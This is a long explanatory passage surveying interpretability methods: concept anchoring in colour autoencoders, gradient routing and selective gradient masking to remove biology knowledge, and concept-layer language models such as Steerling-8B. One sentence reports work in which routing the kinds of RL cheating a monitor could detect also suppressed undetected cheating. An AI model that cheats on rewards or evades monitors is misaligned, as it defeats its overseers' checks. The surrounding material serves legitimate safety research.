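Swap training needs a program for the whole task, and a concept bottleneck needs a list of concepts that covers it. Often a person cares about only a few concepts, such as virology in a language model, and doesn't mind how the network stores everything else. To reserve a place for those few, researchers have tried adding losses that pull labelled examples towards a chosen axis, or leaving the loss alone and controlling which weights each example may change.

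### Pulling labelled examples towards an axis

In *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) trained small autoencoders on colours. Each network compresses the amounts of red, green and blue into four or five units and then rebuilds the colour. They aimed to put pure red on the axis of unit 1 and leave most other colours free.

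The encoder's output z passes through a step that gives it length 1:

ẑ = z / |z|

Every colour therefore lies on the surface of a sphere, and the dot product of two colours' activations equals the cosine of the angle between them. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a weighted sum of penalties:

- The separation penalty averages (ẑᵢ · ẑⱼ)¹⁰⁰ over all pairs of examples in a batch. A cosine of 0.99 gives 0.37 and a cosine of 0.9 gives 0.00003, so it pushes apart only examples that nearly coincide.
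- The anchor penalty is 1 − ẑ · v, where v is the chosen direction, here (1, 0, 0, 0). It is zero for an example that points exactly along v.
- The subspace penalty adds up ẑᵢ² over the units outside a chosen block. It is zero for an example that lies entirely inside the block.

The anchor and subspace penalties apply only to labelled examples, and Fraser and Wielopolski deliberately made the labels rare and noisy. Pure red received the label "red" 8 percent of the time, and an orange halfway to yellow received it 0.8 percent of the time. In a training run of 96,064 examples, about 83 were labelled "red", which is less than 0.1 percent.

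That percentage makes the need for labels look a little smaller than it is, because the data consisted of only 512 distinct colours, each appearing about 190 times. Pure red alone therefore got around 15 labels. A concept such as "legal text", whose examples rarely repeat, could need far more. Fraser and Wielopolski also expect the percentage to rise for concepts that vary in more ways.

In some runs they used the subspace penalty to draw vivid colours towards the plane of units 1 and 2, which took about 108 more labels. An earlier post on the project, *Selective regularization for alignment-focused representation engineering*, reports that the other primary and secondary colours, which were not anchored to a point, ended up at regular intervals around a circle, like a colour wheel with red at the chosen position. Cyan lies directly opposite red, which matters for deletion.

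### Suppressing red and deleting it

With red on a known axis, there are two ways to remove it. Suppression changes the activations while the model runs, by subtracting the part that points along the anchor:

ẑ′ = ẑ − (ẑ · v)v

The general formula also multiplies the subtracted part by a strength that is zero when ẑ · v is negative. Deletion permanently sets to zero the encoder weights and offset that produce unit 1, as well as the decoder weights applied to it. The model then rescales the vector of remaining units to length 1.

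The table shows how much each intervention increased the mean squared error for different colours. The anchored model uses the penalties above. The isolated model also pushes other colours off red's axis.

| Colour | Anchored: suppress | Anchored: delete | Isolated: suppress | Isolated: delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Cyan | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Lime, purple, black, grey, white | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

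After deletion, the models did no better on red than guessing. A model that rebuilt red as middle grey would have an error of 0.25, and one that produced a random colour would average 0.33.

In the anchored model, deleting unit 1 destroyed cyan as well as red, because red has a value near 1 on that unit and cyan has a value near −1. If cyan's activations are (−0.995, 0.08, 0.06, 0), deletion leaves (0, 0.08, 0.06, 0), and rescaling turns this into (0, 0.8, 0.6, 0), which may represent a completely different colour. Suppression removes only positive values, so it does not affect cyan's value on unit 1. Unit 1 detects red well but fails the purity test, since its negative values carry information about cyan.

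The isolated model therefore adds two penalties that apply to every example, labelled or not. The first, ẑ₁², pushes all colours off the axis, and the second, max(0, −ẑ₁), pushes them away from the side opposite red. Both are strong early in training, to clear the axis, and at least the first is almost zero by the halfway point. Meanwhile, the anchor penalty becomes the stronger influence and pulls red into the empty space. Because no other colour lies on the axis, deleting the axis removes only red.

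Deletion was less dependable than the table suggests. Fraser and Wielopolski trained 60 models of each kind, and the table reports the most selective of the best ones. They measured selectivity by how well a colour's similarity to red predicted its error after the intervention (R²). Across all 60 runs, R² was 0.95 ± 0.02 for suppression in the anchored model and 0.86 ± 0.15 for deletion in the isolated model. They also found no fixed set of penalty weights that worked, and tuned the schedules by hand while watching the colours move.

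The method also works for a block of units. In another model, they confined vivid colours to units 1 and 2 and then deleted both units. The error rose by 0.16 to 0.33 for the four hues they report, while black, grey and white stayed intact.

Colours are an easy case because each is only three numbers and the network has at least four units for them, so it never has to store overlapping features as a language model does. In a transformer, information could also bypass an anchored layer through the residual stream, and Fraser and Wielopolski have not yet tested the method on one. They add that an attacker might be able to tell that something was deleted, because the encoder could produce unusually small values for red inputs before rescaling.

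### Choosing which weights an example may change

In ordinary training, an example's error can change every weight that contributed to the output. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, restrict this with a mask that depends on the example. The mask multiplies the gradients as they pass back through the network. A 1 lets a gradient through and a 0 blocks it. In the programming library PyTorch, it takes one line per layer:

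`x = mask * act + (1 - mask) * act.detach()`

Here `act` is the layer's list of activations, and `detach()` returns the same values but lets no gradient back through them.

For example, a layer might have two blocks with one unit each, with the first block reserved for "red". The input is 1, the units multiply it by weights of 0.4 and 0.3, and the next layer adds the two results. The target is 1. The object is red, so the mask is (1, 0).

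1. Going forward, unit 1 is 1 × 0.4 + 0 × 0.4 = 0.4 and unit 2 is 0 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.3 = 0.3. The mask has changed nothing, and the output is 0.7.
2. With the loss ½(output − 1)², the gradient at each unit is 0.7 − 1 = −0.3.
3. Going backward, the gradient reaches unit 1 through the ordinary copy and stays at −0.3. Unit 2's value came from the detached copy, so its gradient is 0.
4. With a learning rate of 0.5, unit 1's weight rises from 0.4 to 0.55 and unit 2's weight stays at 0.3. Ordinary training would have raised both by 0.15.

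For larger blocks, the mask has a run of ones and a run of zeros. It doesn't stop the next layer's weights from learning from the example, because the gradient for the weight on unit 2's output is −0.3 × 0.3 = −0.09. It also doesn't stop unit 2 from responding to red things, since the mask controls only what the unit learns from.

### Splitting a code for digits

Cloud and colleagues tested the method on an autoencoder for handwritten digits with a 32-unit code. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to the top half of the code and 5 to 9 to the bottom half. To check the split, they trained a separate decoder to rebuild every digit from the bottom half alone, without letting this training change the code. If the split is clean, this decoder should fail on 0 to 4. The table gives its average error per pixel.

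| Training | Digits 0–4 | Digits 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
| Routing, with penalties on the code | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Routing, no penalties, one main decoder per group | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| No routing, with penalties | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| No routing, trained on 5–9 only, with activity penalty | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| No routing, trained on 5–9 only, no penalty | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The important penalty is the sum of the absolute activations, which also encourages sparsity. A further penalty on correlation between the halves helped a little. In the bottom row, an encoder that had never seen a 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 still encoded them well enough for a decoder to rebuild them, presumably because all digits share strokes. A penalty is therefore necessary, because a block can encode a concept even when that concept's gradients are kept out of it. The activation penalty makes the block drop information it doesn't need for encoding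 its own digits.

This purity test is stricter than most in this field because the new decoder can use any information the block contains. Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that the clean split depended on heavy penalties and particular settings, and that such a split is unnatural for digits. The same approach split the code of an image classifier with 100 classes, but the classifier became noticeably less accurate.

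### A coordinate for California

Cloud and colleagues also reserved one coordinate of the residual stream while training a 303-million-parameter language model on web text. Wherever the next token was "California", they blocked the gradients in layers 6 to 18 to every residual coordinate except the first.

A language model has an output vector for each token, and the token becomes more likely as the residual stream points further along that vector. After training, the output vector for "California" was the closest to the first coordinate's axis. Next came variants of the same word, then "Oregon", "Colorado", "Texas", "Florida" and "Arizona", none of which had been routed. Adding a single number to the first coordinate steered the model towards writing about California.

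So the coordinate has a causal effect, and the researchers knew where to find it without a search. They did not test whether the rest of the stream also stores California. The neighbouring states suggest the coordinate's meaning is broader than its label. Cloud and colleagues suspect simple attempts to place many concepts this way would make the model worse at predicting text.

### Deleting what the reserved units learned

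If the reserved units hold everything the model knows about a concept, deleting them should remove that knowledge. Cloud and colleagues tested this on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, aiming to remove what it learned from stories that mention trees, forests or woodlands. They added 64 MLP units to each of the first five layers, routed tree-related tokens to them, deleted the units after training, and briefly fine-tuned the model on 64 other stories to repair the damage. For the most tree-specific tokens, they set the mask in the original units to −0.75 instead of 0, so training pushed those units to predict the tokens worse.

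An alternative is to filter the tree stories out of the training data. When every tree story was labelled, the filtered model was the hardest to retrain on trees. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more of the model's ability on tree stories than filtering did, even after the researchers fine-tuned the models on 64 tree stories. But the routed model was also worse at ordinary stories, and it got worse as they routed more data. When given an opening about a girl named Lily, it wrote that she and a friend "found the toy under a big, and the boy was very happy".

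In a larger test, on a model with 0.7 billion parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens, such as "virus", "genome" and "vaccine", to 80 MLP units in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those units raised the loss by 1.69 on hazard-related biology text, but by 1.94 on ordinary web text. The removal looked selective only after 32 steps of repair on web text. The researchers then retrained the model on two biology examples, and the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on biology and 0.03 above it on web text. The gap was almost as large when they left the 20 routed tokens out of the calculation, so the model had lost more than those words.

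### Masking weights instead of activations

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, work done mostly at Anthropic and in its fellows programme, closed one of the gaps in the original method. Their version, selective gradient masking, computes all gradients normally and then sets to zero those of every weight outside the reserved part. In the two-unit example, the next layer's weight on unit 2 would no longer change. The reserved part consists of one of the 32 attention heads and 64 MLP units in every layer, and each training text gets one of three treatments:

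- Text labelled as the target subject runs through the whole model but updates only the reserved weights.
- Some text known to be about other subjects runs with the reserved weights set to zero, so that the rest of the model learns to work without them.
- All remaining text trains the whole model as usual.

In a controlled test, Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target for deletion. They left part of the Spanish text unlabelled and measured how well the model handled Spanish after the deletion. When 20 percent of the Spanish was unlabelled, the model had seen 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens but was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000. By this measure, less than 1 percent of the unlabelled material had leaked into the rest of the model. With filtering, the figure is 100 percent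 by definition, because the model trains on everything the filter misses.

Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. However, the missing labels were chosen at random, whereas a real classifier probably misses the least typical texts.

The more realistic test used a 254-million-parameter model and English Wikipedia, with biology as the target. The labels came from Wikipedia's topic classifier. Shilov and colleagues compared the method with two filters, a weak one that dropped the biology articles and a strict one that also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table shows the drop in ability as a compute penalty. A penalty of 5 percent means an ordinary model could have reached the same loss with 5 percent less computation.

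| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The filters have negative penalties on general knowledge because all the models trained for the same number of steps, and the filtered models spent more of those steps on general articles. The original gradient routing did much worse here, finishing with losses similar to those the weakly filtered model had reached a fifth of the way through training.

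Filtering looks like a reasonable choice in these results, since it removed nearly as much biology knowledge without hurting general performance. Shilov and colleagues concede this, but argue that larger models learn from fewer examples and would pick up more from whatever a filter misses. The results are also limited because they measure loss on text, and the models were too small for tests of dangerous abilities.

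The model also learned biology poorly in the reserved part, with an 85 percent penalty on the subject even before deletion. Letting biology text update more of the shared weights, and doubling or quadrupling the reserved units, improved the full model. In the least restricted version, the penalty on biology was 30 percent before deletion and 88 percent after.

### How fast the knowledge comes back

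Deleting the reserved weights and then retraining the model tests whether the deletion removed the concept completely. If a second copy of the concept remains elsewhere in the network, a little fine-tuning should bring it back. Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of each Wikipedia model on a mixture that was half biology and counted the steps until its biology loss matched that of a model trained on everything.

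RMU fine-tunes a finished model to scramble its internal activations on unwanted text. The RMU model recovered in 50 steps, or about 13 million biology tokens. The weakly filtered model took 325 steps, and the strictly filtered model and the one trained with selective gradient masking both took 350, or about 92 million tokens. RMU had mostly hidden the knowledge, whereas the gradient-masked model, after deletion, had to learn biology about as slowly as a model trained on almost none.

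Part of that resistance could come from the masked model being slightly worse at everything. To check, Shilov and colleagues started the filtered models from earlier checkpoints with the same general loss as the masked model. The masked model still matched the weak filter overall, but its biology loss fell faster at first, which they take to mean that some of the knowledge had been removed only superficially.

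### Why unlabelled examples drift into the reserved place

Surprisingly, a model can train freely on unlabelled Spanish and still keep most of what it learns in the reserved weights. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption, and the two-unit layer shows how it could work. After the layer has trained on many labelled red objects, a new red object might give activations of 0.8 in unit 1 and 0.1 in unit 2, so the output is 0.9 and the error is only −0.1. If the object has no label, both units can learn from it, but the error is so small that, with a learning rate of 0.5, unit 2's weight rises by just 0.05. If unit 1 had learned nothing about red and started at 0.1, the error would have been −0.8 and unit 2's weight would have risen by 0.4.

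A related effect occurs in the next layer's weights. The gradient for each weight is the error times the activation it multiplies, so the weight on unit 1 changes eight times as much as the weight on unit 2. Because the reserved unit is much more active on red objects, further learning about them mostly changes the weight on that unit.

Absorption requires the reserved units to be active on unlabelled examples. Cloud and colleagues compared their method with DEMix, which sends labelled tree stories through one module and everything else, including unlabelled tree stories, through another. Absorption didn't occur in DEMix, and deleting the tree module had no useful effect unless every tree story was labelled.

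Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption directly by measuring how strongly each text would change the weights, relative to their size, with no mask applied. Spanish text mostly changed the reserved weights, and English text mostly changed the ordinary ones. But English text changed the ordinary weights only slightly more than Spanish text did. The size of the updates therefore can't explain how little Spanish leaked, and their direction probably matters too.

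Two later projects found the same tendency in larger models. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, added a small module to each MLP for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. In an 800-million-parameter model with labels on only half the data, deleting a subject's module left the model as good at that subject as an ordinary model 60 percent of the way through training. Filtering left it as good as an ordinary model 85 percent of the way through. When all the data was labelled, deletion and filtering worked about equally well, as did small add-on modules trained afterwards on top of a filtered model.

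Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* that routing only the kinds of cheating a monitor could detect also suppressed kinds it could not detect.

Roland and colleagues say it is still an open question what happens when the missing labels follow a pattern. They also note that Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, has not applied the method to its production models.

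### When a wanted ability shares the same knowledge

Absorption also captures concepts that nobody wanted to remove. The coordinate for California absorbed Oregon and Texas, and deleting biology from the Wikipedia model caused a 38 percent penalty on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Some of that loss is unavoidable because the model learns some medicine from biology articles. Even the weak filter, which left every medical article in place, caused a 7 percent penalty. Still, at any given level of ability in these neighbouring subjects, selective gradient masking left the model with less biology than either filter did.

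A text on virology also teaches general biology, statistics and grammar. If training on it updates only the virology module, that module may end up holding some of this shared knowledge, and deleting the module would remove that knowledge too. If training on it updates every weight, knowledge of virology spreads through the model. Roland and colleagues control this trade-off by setting the probability that a specialised text also updates the shared weights, which was one half in their main experiment. Raising this probability makes the full model better at the subject but the deletion less thorough. They accept that where two abilities overlap heavily, no method may be able to separate them.

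Removing the specialised part may also remove too little. Cloud and colleagues point out that general biology contains much of the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon, so a model could work out what it was never directly taught. A user can also put the missing facts into the prompt. Models trained on filtered data are vulnerable to this, and Shilov and colleagues expect their own models to be too.

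## Concept layers inside language models

Gradient routing reserves parts of the network for a few subjects, while a concept layer in a language model is meant to show the concepts behind every word the model writes. This is much harder for free text than for bird classification. A bird classifier answers one question, and experts can list the relevant attributes. The next word of a text can depend on any subject, as well as on tone, grammar or the spelling of a name two pages earlier, so no list of concepts covers everything the model needs.

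Labels are also less exact for text than for images. In "The tenant stopped paying, so the landlord went to court", the concept "contract law" belongs to the whole sentence rather than to any one word. *Concept whitening* could use pictures cropped to single objects, but text has no equivalent. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) observes that many methods for text rely on a fixed list of concepts, a list proposed by a language model, or a single concept stage near the output. Both systems described below put their concepts just before the output.

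### Concept units for classifying text

Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, began with text classification. For each class in a dataset, they asked ChatGPT for related concepts, such as "overpriced" for negative customer reviews. They then used a small model to turn every concept and every text into a vector, and took the dot product of the two vectors as the concept's label for that text. Asking a language model whether each concept applied to each text would have been impractical, because 476 concepts and 560,000 encyclopedia articles make about 267 million questions.

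Sun and colleagues corrected these rough labels by setting negative values to zero, along with the values for any concept that ChatGPT had listed under a class other than the text's own. They then fine-tuned a pretrained language model and a layer with one unit per concept to reproduce the pattern of corrected labels. A ReLU set the layer's negative outputs to zero, and a linear layer with few nonzero weights predicted the class. The table gives the accuracy of this prediction.

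| Texts | Concepts | Uncorrected labels | Corrected labels | Ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 208 | 90.1% | 94.1% | 94.6% |
| Customer reviews | 248 | 93.1% | 98.1% | 97.8% |
| News stories | 216 | 90.1% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| Encyclopedia articles | 476 | 98.3% | 99.3% | 99.2% |

The correction gives the concept units information about the answer. If a positive review complains about the prices, the target for "overpriced" is zero, because ChatGPT listed that concept under negative reviews. A unit can therefore match its targets partly by detecting whether the review is negative. The majority labels for birds had a similar flaw. Some of the correction's average gain of 3.5 points probably comes from this class information rather than from better concept detection.

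The units affect the output. When Sun and colleagues removed the "overpriced" unit from the customer-review model, its predictions for 2,726 test reviews changed from negative to positive. A separate language model classified 79 percent of those reviews as complaining about overpricing. In the other 21 percent, the unit may have been responding to some other complaint.

Human raters also scored how well the units' names matched the texts that activated them most. The average was 4.12 out of 5, against 2.75 for an older approach in which a language model labels the concepts. That approach was so slow that Sun and colleagues gave it only 1,000 labelled texts per dataset, so the comparison shows the effect of slow labelling more than which units would be better with equal data.

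### Keeping concept information out of the other units

A model needs far more information to write text than a list of concepts can supply. For generation, Sun and colleagues therefore added two parallel layers at the end of Llama 3 8B, one with a unit for each concept and one with unlabelled units for everything else. A final linear layer takes both layers' outputs and scores each word fragment (token) in the vocabulary. The concepts were the classes of each dataset, such as world, sport, business and technology news.

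If the unlabelled units also store the concept, the final layer can ignore the concept unit. To prevent this, a linear classifier learns to predict the concept from the unlabelled units, while those units learn to make its prediction useless. Their loss is

Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

where pₖ is the probability that the classifier gives to concept k. With four news topics, a confident prediction of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 gives a loss of −0.17, and four equal probabilities give −1.39, the lowest possible value. The classifier plays no part once training ends.

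To test whether the concept units control the generated text, Sun and colleagues started from an empty prompt, set one unit to 100 and the others to zero, and used a separate classifier to check whether the resulting text matched the chosen concept. The chance levels in the table assume that all classes are equally likely.

| Texts | Concepts | Concept detected | Control with adversarial training | Control without it | Chance |
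|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 2 | 96.4% | 82% | 57% | 50% |
| Customer reviews | 2 | 98.6% | 95% | 69% | 50% |
| News stories | 4 | 94.4% | 85% | 52% | 25% |
| Encyclopedia articles | 14 | 99.2% | 76% | 21% | 7% |

Removing adversarial training barely changed detection but greatly reduced control, although control remained better than chance. A unit's accuracy as a detector was therefore again a poor guide to its causal effect. The adversary is weak, however. It is a linear classifier, so it can't detect information that the unlabelled units store in a nonlinear form, and at most 14 concepts had to be hidden from it.

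Fluency suffered in some cases. Perplexity, which is higher when another language model assigns the generated text a lower probability, rose on customer reviews from 6.6 for an ordinary fine-tuned model to 13.0. The adversary was not the main cause, since perplexity was already 12.4 without it. On encyclopedia articles, perplexity fell slightly. Sun and colleagues consider such differences minor because garbled text can reach 500.

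They also built a chatbot with four concept units. Two detect whether the user's question is harmless or harmful, and two determine whether the answer is harmless or toxic. Detection was right 99.96 percent of the time and control worked 91 percent of the time. Because different units do the two jobs, recognising a harmful question doesn't by itself make the answer safe, and a person or a rule has to set the answer units.

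### Where Steerling-8B's concepts come from

Fourteen concepts are far too few for a general language model. Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, has 33,732. The company Guide Labs announced its release in February 2026 and claimed that the model can trace any token it generates to the input, to concepts and to training data (*Steerling-8B*, 2026). *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the training.

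No existing list was large enough, so they built one from the training text:

1. They split 6.6 million documents into 44 million passages of roughly 150 tokens, or 256 for mathematics and code. A language model tagged each passage with short phrases. For a passage about a computer game, the tags included "video-games", "random-generation" and "informative".
2. This gave 14 million distinct tags. An algorithm grouped similar ones into 80,000 clusters, and the researchers discarded about 17,000 that a language model found incoherent. The language model named the remaining clusters, and repeated merging removed near-duplicates.
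3. They trained a smaller model to predict the resulting concepts and used it to label about 11 billion passages.

Nearly all the concepts describe subject matter. About 80 describe tone, 38 refer to demographic groups, and 8 concern AI safety. Science accounts for 38 percent of the list, which reflects the training text rather than a judgment about importance.

A language model scored how well labels fitted their passages on a scale from 1 to 5, where 2 means the concept is at least minimally present. Concepts derived from the original tags averaged 3.50, but the smaller model's predictions, which Steerling-8B learns from, averaged 2.94. People scored matched samples from the earlier steps about 0.4 higher than the language model did. The scores cover only assigned labels, so they don't measure how many concepts the labeling missed.

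Madsen and colleagues also tested whether the concepts mean anything to people. They showed participants the words most typical of each of 100 concepts, without its name. Participants recognised a concept in 55 percent of responses and thought the words were noise in 17 percent. For 34 of the concepts, raters also scored possible names without knowing who had written them. Machine-written names averaged 3.98 out of 5 and names written by participants 3.50, while names of related but different concepts scored below 3. The names therefore usually describe the clusters well, but the labels on individual passages could still be wrong.

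### Known concepts, unknown concepts and a remainder

Steerling-8B fills in masked tokens in blocks of 64, using the surrounding block and all earlier text, whereas most language models predict one token at a time from left to right. The concept layer doesn't depend on this method, and Madsen and colleagues also trained smaller left-to-right models with a concept layer.

For each token, the main network produces a list of numbers h, its hidden state, which would normally go straight to the output layer. A "known head" turns h into a score kᵢ between 0 and 1 for each labelled concept. An "unknown head" does the same for about 101,000 concepts that have no labels. Each concept also has a learned vector, Kᵢ or Uⱼ, of the same length as h. The model multiplies the vectors by their scores, adds them up, and calculates what is left over:

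k̂ = Σᵢ kᵢKᵢ

û = Σⱼ uⱼUⱼ

ε = h − k̂ − û

The output layer receives k̂ + û + ε. The last part, ε, is the residual channel.

For example, suppose the model is filling the gap in "The dispute over the lease went to ___" and the hidden state is (2.6, 1.6). There are two known concepts. "Contract law" has the vector (2, 1) and a score of 0.9, and "tennis" has the vector (1, 2) and a score of 0.1. A single unknown concept has the vector (0.8, 0.2) and a score of 0.5. Then k̂ is (1.9, 1.1), û is (0.4, 0.1), and the residual is (0.3, 0.4).

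### From a passage's label to a token's score

The labels name the concepts in a passage but not the tokens that express them. The concept loss therefore compares each label with the probability that the concept appears at least once:

P = 1 − Πₜ (1 − kₜ)

where kₜ is the concept's score at token t, and the product runs over the masked tokens in the passage. If a passage has three masked tokens, "landlord", "the" and "lease", and their scores for "contract law" are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7, then

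P = 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.784

The loss is −ln 0.784 = 0.24 if the passage has the label and −ln 0.216 = 1.53 if it doesn't. One high score is enough to make the loss low when the label is present, but when it is absent, the loss is low only if every score is low.

For a positive label, the gradient on each token's raw score, before the sigmoid, is proportional to kₜ. The raw score for "lease" is therefore pushed up seven times as strongly as the one for "the", and learning tends to concentrate on the tokens that already respond most. But this concentration isn't required. In a passage with 150 masked tokens, kₜ = 0.01 at every token gives P = 0.78, almost the same as in the example, even though no token clearly expresses the concept.

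The formula also treats every unlabeled concept as absent, although the annotator may have missed it. And because the formula averages over all 33,732 concepts, a low loss is easy to reach. If a passage has ten labels, and the model gives each of those concepts a probability of only 0.1 and every other concept zero, the average loss is about 0.0007. Steerling-8B's measured concept loss of 0.002 is therefore weak evidence that it detects the concepts present.

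### Training the unknown part

The unknown head should represent what the known concepts leave out. To define its target, training replaces the known scores with the labels, 1 or 0, and subtracts the resulting sum from the hidden state:

û* = h − Σᵢ yᵢKᵢ

The reconstruction loss is the squared distance between û and û*. In the example, if "contract law" is labeled as present and "tennis" as absent, the target is (2.6, 1.6) − (2, 1) = (0.6, 0.6). The unknown head's output of (0.4, 0.1) gives a loss of 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.29. Even if û equaled û*, the residual would not be zero, because the known scores are 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 1 and 0.

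Reconstruction alone would let the unknown concepts duplicate known ones, so an independence loss penalises covariance between k̂ and û across the masked tokens in a batch. Training holds k̂ fixed in this loss, so only the unknown head has to adapt. Like concept whitening, the loss detects only linear dependence. It also penalises concepts that naturally occur together, as the independence penalties for images do.

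The unknown concepts are also limited in what they can represent. Storing 101,000 full-length vectors would take too much memory, so Madsen and colleagues build all of them from 256 shared directions. In a test model with 1.5 billion parameters, the hidden state had 2,304 coordinates, but û could vary along only 256 directions whatever the scores, so the residual had to represent more.

Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* presents a sample of the unknown concepts with names given after training. It criticises post-hoc methods, arguing that a model's activations can be split in infinitely many ways and nothing determines which is right. The unknown part of Steerling-8B has much the same problem. No labels determine its concepts, so people must interpret them afterwards, as they do with a sparse autoencoder.

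### Withdrawing the true labels

The known head's scores are nearly random early in training, so Madsen and colleagues at first give the output layer the labels instead, replacing k̂ with Σᵢ yᵢKᵢ. This resembles independent training in a concept bottleneck and is likewise partly meant to limit leakage. However, the labels treated as true are the annotator's predictions.

The probability of this replacement fell from 1 to 0.5 during the main training run, which covered 1.2 trillion tokens. In small tests, lowering it further made the concept vectors fit their names less well. But labels aren't available when people use the model, so a second stage of 150 billion tokens lowered the probability to zero. For the unknown head, û* took the place of labels and was phased out in a similar way. From then on, only the concept loss and the independence losses discouraged leakage through the concept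 scores.

The second stage changed the concept layer in other ways too:

- Each token now uses only its 32 highest-scoring known concepts and 128 highest-scoring unknown ones, so a person has at most 160 concept terms to inspect.
- Training drops the residual at random at a rate of 0.3, up from 0.1, so that the model learns to rely on it less.
- Half the weight of the independence loss moves to covariance between the known concepts and the residual, which the first version had left free to hold a second copy.

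In short phases early in this stage, the model also trained on about 400 million tokens that had their own concept labels. The researchers added a concept's vector to the network's earlier layers at the labelled tokens. One loss, −log k, trained the known head to score that concept highly at those tokens, and another raised the probability of words typical of the concept.

### Splitting a score into concept terms

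The output layer gives each possible token y a score by taking the dot product of its input with a vector of weights W_y. The dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products, so

score(y) = Σᵢ kᵢ(Kᵢ · W_y) + Σⱼ uⱼ(Uⱼ · W_y) + ε · W_y

In the example, let the weights for "court" be (1, 0.5):

| Part | Vector | Contribution to "court" |
|---|---|---|
| Contract law | 0.9 × (2, 1) = (1.8, 0.9) | 2.25 |
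| Tennis | 0.1 × (1, 2) = (0.1, 0.2) | 0.20 |
| Unknown concept | 0.5 × (0.8, 0.2) = (0.4, 0.1) | 0.45 |
| Residual | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.50 |
| Total | (2.6, 1.6) | 3.40 |

The split is exact, unlike a sparse autoencoder's approximate reconstruction of a layer. It also predicts the effect of an edit. Setting "contract law" to zero and leaving the other parts unchanged lowers the score for "court" by exactly 2.25, to 1.15. To explain a whole passage, Madsen and colleagues add up each concept's contributions to the tokens the model produced there.

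The model by Sun and colleagues allows the same kind of sum. It stores a separate weight for each concept-token pair, whereas Steerling-8B calculates that weight as Kᵢ · W_y.

### Why nothing is blocked

The split would be just as exact if the concepts were meaningless. Suppose the known head fails and gives "contract law" a score of 0 instead of 0.9. The residual is whatever remains, so it grows from (0.3, 0.4) to (2.1, 1.3). Its contribution to "court" grows from 0.50 to 2.75, but the total is still 3.40. As long as the residual is kept, k̂ + û + ε always equals h, so the output layer receives exactly what it would have received without a concept layer. The concept layer therefore isn't a bottleneck in the original sense, because information can reach the output without passing through the concepts.

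In *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) described an earlier version that passed on only k̂ + û, and wrote that "every prediction must go through concepts". They reported almost no loss of accuracy. But when Madsen and colleagues removed the residual from their 1.5-billion-parameter test model, it became clearly worse at predicting text. Its accuracy on HellaSwag levelled off at about 31 percent, compared with 36 percent with the residual. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the right ending for a passage, and guessing gives 25 percent. Madsen and colleagues therefore kept the residual. Removing it may have hurt performance more because the unknown concepts were limited to 256 directions.

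Since the architecture doesn't force the model to use concepts, training has to encourage it to do so. Randomly removing the residual during training means the model sometimes has to predict tokens from the concepts alone, and the reconstruction loss trains the unknown head to leave a smaller residual. To measure how well this works, Madsen and colleagues add up the absolute contributions of the known part, the unknown part and the residual, then calculate the share that doesn't come from the residual. In the example, that share is 2.90 out of 3.40, or 85 percent, but only 72 percent comes from concepts with names. A model could therefore have a high share while relying heavily on unlabelled concepts.

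In their survey of interpretable language models, Gao and colleagues still count models with side channels as interpretable by construction, but they describe side channels as making a model more capable while making its explanations match its computation less closely.

The split has another limit that no training pressure on the residual can remove. It starts from the hidden state, after all the main network's layers have run, so it shows that a high score for "contract law" raised the score for "court" but not how the network computed that high score from words like "lease" and "dispute". Ismail and colleagues trace concept scores back to input words by measuring how each score changes as each word's vector moves gradually from a mask to its real value. This identifies influential words but not the steps in between. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim the whole model is understandable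 to people, and that a concept's contribution can be correct while its name is incomplete, for instance if a "sports" score also encodes gender.

### Aligned scores, unaligned vectors

Steerling-8B's concept scores are aligned units, because each has a fixed place in the list and the researchers decided what it should represent before training. Concepts in the main network aren't aligned in this way. The vector for "contract law", (2, 1), is a learned direction that lies along neither axis of the hidden state, like redness in the rotated street-object layer. Setting one coordinate of the hidden state to zero would damage many concepts and might not completely remove any of them.

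The vectors also have to overlap, since the hidden state has far fewer coordinates (2,304 in the test model) than there are known concepts (33,732). Madsen and colleagues write that their design sidesteps superposition because each concept has its own vector, but this is true only of the list of scores, which has room for every concept. The concepts still share dimensions in the hidden state from which the model computes that list.

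A concept has two directions in the hidden state. The known head detects it with one set of learned weights, and the model writes it to the output with another, Kᵢ. The main training run didn't require the two to align. After that run, adding a concept's vector to earlier layers didn't always raise the concept's own score, particularly for less common concepts, and roughly a third never became active at any strength. The second stage added losses meant to fix this.

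### Designing concepts instead of finding them

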